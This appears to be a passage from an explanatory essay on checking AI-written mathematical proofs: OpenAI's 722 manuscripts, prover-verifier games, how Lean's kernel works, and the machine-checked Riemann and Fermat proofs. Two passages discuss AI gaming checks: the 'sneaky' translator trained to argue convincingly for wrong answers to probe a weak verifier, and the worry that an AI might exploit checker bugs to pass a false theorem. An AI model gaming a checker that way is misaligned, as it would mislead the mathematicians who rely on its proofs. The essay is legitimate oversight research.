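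In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao also argues that people can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem, and that the bottleneck has become verifying and evaluating them. First Proof supports his view, since a solution cost a few dollars to produce but took more than a day of expert time to judge.

He also argues that slow human proofs have useful side effects, because the people who write them develop expertise and record instructive dead ends. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, reported by The Indian Express, he said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends and that optimising for it alone now harms mathematics. On this view, a correct proof that nobody understands is worth much less than it appears, even if a supervisor has every reason to accept it.

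### 722 manuscripts at once

Three days before that lecture, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts come from the attempts that appeared to succeed.

On 7 October, the first day of outside reading, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the error spread to the other two because they used a construction from that manuscript. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. That is fair, but the low number of withdrawals is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because hardly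 anyone had had time to look.

Of the 719 main results that remained, 300 had Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other 419 depended on human readers. Refereeing them at the rate of the Harvard meeting would take more than 600 working days of expert time, and the solutions refereed at that meeting were at most 12 pages long. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, found that some of the OpenAI manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long.

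Outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the company's AI-generated results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that it had, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely because, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company consulted the group about how to release the work and acknowledged that some results without formal proofs could contain problems.

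Some specialists could not get far enough to look for errors. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* summarises an article by Melissa Lee for The Conversation, in which she describes a senior colleague who found a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He thought the text so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the answer that the result was a serious hallucination. Neither reaction shows that a proof is wrong, but the colleague's shows that even a reader who knows the problem well may be unable to follow a proof. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objected in The Indian Express to leaving researchers with the unpaid work of checking proofs that might not have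 been written for people.

Xie tried to make the collection easier to read. For 38 prominent families, an AI system read the source argument and picked out its new lemmas and constructions, and a later review checked the stated theorems and some of the supporting arguments. The survey does not certify the proofs. Xie also used a lemma from one manuscript to derive a new result about the size of logical circuits. A reader can do that by understanding only what the lemma states, but if the lemma is false, the proof of the new result fails, as happened with the two manuscripts that relied on the sign error.

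The Hodge manuscript shows how far use can run ahead of understanding. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, predicts which features of certain geometric shapes come from smaller shapes defined by equations. OpenAI's model claims to prove it for a special class, the CM abelian varieties. Xie lists no formal proof for this result, so confidence in it has to come from people who have read the argument. Argumenty i Fakty, relaying a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who said that the result had made his own work easier but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof even now. (In the same report, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, describes answers arriving before their explanations.)

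Kim's remark leaves open whether someone has confirmed the proof line by line without understanding why it works, as the referees did to some extent with problem 6. That would be hard for an argument this long and difficult. Until someone does it, mathematicians who build on the theorem are trusting the machine that wrote the proof.

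## Dividing steps until a simple checker suffices

A reader who can't judge a step can ask the writer to divide it. For example, the earlier claim was that two numbers with sum 10 and product 21 have squares that add to 58. If the writer also states that (a + b)² = 100 and 2ab = 42, the reader only has to expand a bracket and subtract. The writer still has to think of squaring the sum. If writers kept dividing steps, they might reach ones so small that a program with no mathematical judgement could check them.

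Smaller steps also give the checker more chances to miss an error. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an error that the checker misses. The whole proof is sound with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Dividing every step into ten gives 200 steps. If the chance of a missed error falls to 0.2% per step, the proof is sound with probability 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. If it falls to 0.05%, the probability is about 90%. Dividing each step into ten makes the proof more reliable only if the chance of a missed error per step falls by more than a factor of about ten.

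### Proofs in layers

In the 1990s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed that mathematicians write proofs as numbered outlines. The proof of each statement is indented beneath it as a list of smaller statements, and each statement cites the earlier ones it uses. Here is a proof in this style that the square of an odd number is odd.

1. n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, because n is odd.
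2. n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
   - 2.1. n² = (2k + 1)², by step 1.
   - 2.2. (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1, by expanding the bracket.
   - 2.3. 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, by taking out a factor of 2.
3. n² is odd, by step 2 and the definition of odd.

The same text serves readers of different ability, since a mathematician can accept step 2 immediately and skip the lines under it, while a student can read them all. With the references, readers don't have to search for a condition stated pages earlier.

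But the writer decides where to stop dividing steps. Lamé would probably have put his claim about nth powers on the lowest level because he thought it was obvious. The layers show a reader which claims have no further support, but the reader still has to judge those claims.

### Training a model to write for a weak checker

A developer can also train a model to write solutions that a weak checker can follow. In a prover-verifier game, a prover model writes solutions, a less capable verifier model estimates whether each one is right, and the two train against each other. Kirchner and colleagues applied this to grade-school mathematics in 2024. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that their prover solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the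 "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by giving the solving and the explaining to different models.

1. A solver trains only to reach right answers, and then stays fixed.
2. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the right answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one.
3. A verifier reads both kinds of text and learns to predict whether the final answer is right.
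4. The translator trains again, with the verifier's scores as part of its reward, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role exposes weaknesses in the verifier. If the verifier accepts any solution with neat equations, the sneaky translator learns to write neat equations, and the verifier has to learn a better test. The faithful translator then has to write in a way that passes that test.

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single prover trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3%. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, since the older method lost 35 points here but only 20 in the original work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

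It is less clear that the solutions became easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They observed that the solutions grew shorter and more structured, but a shorter solution may have larger steps. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong arguments, which is some evidence that the verifier improved.

Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that, in an idealised version of the game, play is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts every translation with a right answer and rejects every text with a wrong one. A verifier that solved each problem itself and compared answers would meet both conditions on the verifier, however badly the translator wrote. The pressure to write clearly must therefore come from the verifier's limits. In the main experiment the verifier had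 1.5 billion parameters and the translator 7 billion. With a verifier of only 0.5 billion, the writing showed little visible improvement, so a checker can also be too weak to improve the writing much.

The verifier is trained on known answers, but its judgment of a text is still a statistical guess. A proof assistant applies fixed rules instead.

### What a kernel does with a two-line proof

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses the theorem about odd numbers as an example in his slides. The definition he gives Lean is that n is odd if there is a k with n = 2k + 1. A two-line proof that n × n is odd could go like this:

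1. Take the k for which n = 2k + 1.
2. Then n × n = 2m + 1 for m = 2k² + 2k, by algebra.

The writer doesn't have to spell out the algebra. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean divides the work between two parts. The elaborator is a large program that translates the writer's shorthand into a minimal formal language. When it meets "by algebra", it runs a procedure that writes out a derivation. The kernel is small and only checks the result. In simplified form, it does the following:

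1. It looks up the definition of odd, and finds that the proof must supply a whole number m and a derivation of n × n = 2m + 1.
2. It confirms that 2k² + 2k is a whole number, because k is one and adding or multiplying whole numbers always gives another.
3. It puts 2k² + 2k in place of m, so the equation to derive is n × n = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
4. It goes through the derivation. Where a line cites a rule such as a(b + c) = ab + ac, the kernel fits the rule to the expression, makes the substitution and compares the result with the next line.
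5. It compares the last line with the equation from step 3.

If a bug in the elaborator produces a faulty derivation, the comparison fails. Only the kernel has to be free of errors, so its designers keep it small.

Suppose the writer had chosen m = 2k² + k. The equation to derive would then be n × n = 4k² + 2k + 1. For k = 1 that gives 9 = 7, so no derivation exists and the kernel would reject any attempt. The kernel would not suggest 2k² + 2k, because it has no procedure for choosing m. Someone could write a search program that tried many values of m and tested each with the kernel, but the ability to find the proof would then lie in the search program.

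The kernel also rejects a proof with a gap, since it accepts only what the text derives. To use Lamé's step, a writer would have to prove that the numbers in question factor uniquely.

### What small steps cost the writer

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formalised proof divided by the length of the ordinary one, usually after compressing both files so that spacing and long names don't count. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built one of the earliest proof-checking systems. About 25 years ago, Freek Wiedijk, who studies such systems, found factors of around four for several texts.

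Formalising a proof takes more effort than the extra length suggests. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, told Spektrum in *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks, even when every concept in it already exists in the computer. On software, De Moura told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so developers did it only in critical areas such as cryptography.

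AI systems now do much of this work, and the code they write can be very long. Axiom Math used AI agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that about 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. If a printed page has about 40 lines, that is some 50 lines of code for each line of text. This ratio is not a de Bruijn factor, which compares compressed texts.

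Dividing a proof can also lower the ability each writer needs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes "blueprints", which show every statement in a proof and which others it depends on. For the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend could pick one statement and prove it, but someone who understood the whole argument had to write the blueprint first.

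### Two proofs that people could not settle

Mathematicians have sometimes turned to a proof assistant because human readers could not settle whether a proof was right. According to the Kepler conjecture, no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculations. Xataka reports that, after four years, the 12 referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* were "99% sure" that it was correct. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to have a machine check the proof. The project finished in August 2014.

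In 2020, Peter Scholze, one of the critics of Mochizuki's proof, sought a machine check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He had "some small lingering doubts" about it, and according to Spektrum, nobody else knew the area well enough to verify the argument. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed it in about half a year, with only minor corrections.

According to slides from Lean (2026), Commelin's team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Lean helped because it shows the writer what remains to be proved at each point, so team members could work on a small statement without keeping the whole argument in mind. This goes further than the claim that a checker needn't be able to find a proof, because the team wrote the formal version. But they were skilled mathematicians and had Scholze's argument to follow. Their work supports the idea that dividing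 a proof lowers the competence needed to write it out, but not the idea that little competence is needed.

### 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes spread out. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find and are called trivial. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found in about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. He published no conventional paper. The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

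Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from the note that Alpöge published with the code. In the note, Alpöge describes guiding Claude towards a promising setting and then watching it outpace him. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He warned that his account of them "might make zero sense" and said that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

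The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formalised mathematics, certified the proof. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" that it is correct. It answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on his blog eight days before the release:

- Is the formal statement the right one?
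- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

A kernel answers only part of this list. Whether the formal statement is the right one is a question for people.

### Whether the theorem is the right theorem

Suppose the file had defined the hypothesis as a claim about zeros with real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the claim would be vacuously true, and a short proof of it would pass every kernel.

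Alpöge did not write the definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, before anyone had a proof that it could have been made to fit. In words, it says that a complex number s has real part 1/2 if

- the zeta function is 0 at s;
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n;
- s is not 1.

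Even this short definition takes some knowledge to read. Lean counts the natural numbers from 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. A reader who thought they started at 1 would conclude that the definition had left in −2, a zero with the wrong real part, and that the statement was therefore false. The third condition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A reader also has to trust that Mathlib's zeta function is the usual one.

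Two independent programs compared Mathlib's statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found them identical. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, instead tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test because an error in the definition of the zeta function would probably interfere with such a proof.

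The released code also proves a "generalized" Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland (2026) points out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this covers only Dirichlet L-functions, a family of close relatives of the zeta function. People also use the name for wider claims.

### Checking the checkers

Sutherland ran several checkers on the day of the release. Some worked through the compiled files one by one, and others read a single exported copy of the whole proof, which takes up about 62 gigabytes. The table shows the position at 22:05 UTC. (A thread is one of several computations that run side by side.)

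| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | each of the 175,187 files | accepted all |
| lean4lean | each of the 175,187 files | accepted all, five of them after a second run |
| nanoda, written in the language Rust | the full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | the full export | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Lean's own kernel | the full export | still running, on one thread |

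The joint statement of the following day lists Lean's own kernel among the programs that had checked the export.

The five files that needed a second run had hit lean4lean's limit on the number of steps because they contain long calculations. A simple rule can still take a lot of work to apply, as when adding two 900-digit numbers. Older versions of con-leche could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. They reported this separately from a rejection, a distinction most of Heegner's readers did not make.

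Sutherland also listed the axioms the proof depends on, which are only Lean's standard three. Roughly, these axioms make two claims equal if they imply each other, let one pick an element from any non-empty collection, and let one treat related objects as equal, like 1 and 13 on a clock. A Lean file can compile with an unfinished proof or an added assumption, but either would appear in the list.

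Con-leche checked 1,468,418 definitions and theorems. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of hiding an error, the chance that all of them were sound would be only about 23%, so no human reader could be careful enough to check them all. A program that applies the rules correctly will do so every time. Its mistakes come from bugs rather than chance, and a bug may let through every proof that triggers it.

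Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of such bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people began to worry that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug instead. Breitner has not seen a system try this unless someone told it to. If one did, it would be searching for the inputs on which the checker fails, and a false theorem could pass.

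The developers' main defence had been to write several checkers separately, hoping that they would not share a bug. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, thought a checker should also come with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Con-leche has such a proof, which assumes the ordinary axioms of set theory. The proof also guards against a flaw in Lean's logic itself, which a second program applying the same logic would not detect. One still has to trust whatever checks this proof, and trust a computer to run con-leche as written, but that is much less to trust than 17 million lines from an AI system.

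Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model wrote the proof. Nobody has to rely on Claude's report of the result, because Sutherland published the files and commands, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same export. The checkers read that export instead of the original code, so malicious instructions in the code could not interfere with them.

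Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker has an unnoticed bug. That seems right, provided the definitions are also correct.

Con-leche can't discover proofs, yet in just over three minutes it confirmed an argument that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. Checking a proof's steps can therefore take far less ability than producing the proof. The checker could be this simple because Claude had written everything out, including details that experts could have filled in themselves. A kernel accepts a proof only if every detail is there and correct.

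ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it. Alpöge conceded that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and expects others to simplify it greatly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains the methods. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication, a further wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

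### Fermat in 11 days

Claude had already formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof people did understand. Andrew Wiles completed that proof in the 1990s, and Buzzard has led an effort to formalise it since 2024, on a five-year grant. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checks.

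Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Experts had accepted the theorem for decades, so a machine check could hardly make them more confident. We learn more about how much labour it takes to divide a proof into small steps. De Moura recalls that in April Buzzard had laughed when someone asked whether AI would help with his project. If AI agents can translate a known proof in days, a supervisor who wants a machine-checked proof no longer has to ask for years of expert labour.

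For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents could draw on a literature that experts had read and corrected, and Lean confirmed a translation of it. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the only complete version, so almost all confidence in the result comes from the checkers.

They also differ in how much a reader must know to be sure that Lean has proved the right thing. Fermat's theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who remembers school algebra could read a formal statement of it with a little help. The Riemann hypothesis needs the zeta function, and other theorems need far more. In *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future*, Hartnett describes how three mathematicians defined perfectoid spaces, which Scholze introduced, in Lean. They had to combine more than 3,000 definitions, with 30,000 connections between them. A mistake in one of those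 definitions could change what every theorem about perfectoid spaces means, and the kernel would not detect it.

### What the kernel leaves to people

A proof can pass every check and still leave readers arguing about what it proves. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects. OpenAI's proof has hundreds of thousands of lines, and members of the Lean community passed it through checkers they had built. Even so, Superinteressante reports that mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question. According to Hindustan Times, the result concerns a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the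 fluid. A kernel cannot judge whether that version is close enough, because that requires knowing the subject and what the people who posed the problem wanted.

Translating an argument also takes competence when the goal is to check the argument and not just the theorem. If someone formalises a paper and Lean accepts the theorem, the theorem is true, but the paper may contain errors that the translator corrected. Commelin's team made such corrections to the work of Scholze and Clausen. A supervisor who wants to know whether an AI system's stated reasoning was sound therefore has to compare the formal proof with that reasoning in ordinary language.

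These tasks are usually much smaller than reading the proof. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines, and experts had examined it before the proof existed. Definitions in a shared library also become more trustworthy with use, because a wrong one tends to produce results that somebody recognises as absurd. A new theory has no such history, and a supervisor could depend most on the AI system's own definitions in the areas where the system has gone furthest beyond what people know.

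### Where the dividing doesn't end

In mathematics, people can keep dividing a step until they reach rules that everyone accepts, but in law, medicine or policy they can't. In the earlier example, a step set a gentamicin dose by weight alone for a patient with failing kidneys. A kernel could confirm the multiplication, and that the dose follows from a formal rule that every adult gets 5 mg per kg. But the error is in the rule, which makes no exception for this patient. Someone who knows pharmacology would have to add conditions for kidney function, age, other drugs and whatever else matters, and could never be sure that the list was complete.

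Dividing the step would still help. A writer who has to state "the usual dose is safe for this patient" separately gives a pharmacist a definite claim to reject. But the pharmacist can't check that claim just by comparing symbols, because its truth depends on how the drug behaves in that patient's body.

Legal rules often contain words that require judgment to apply. If a contract requires payment "within a reasonable time", a program can count the days, but a judge has to decide whether 45 days is reasonable for this kind of contract. In a policy argument, the step from "the tax will raise the price of sugary drinks" to "people will drink fewer of them" rests on evidence about how people behave. One can divide that step into claims about shops, prices and habits, but each of those also needs evidence.

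Parts of these fields do have exact rules. Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A kernel can confirm that a payment follows from the regulations and the facts on file, but if the amount depends on whether two people live together as a couple, someone has to find that out.
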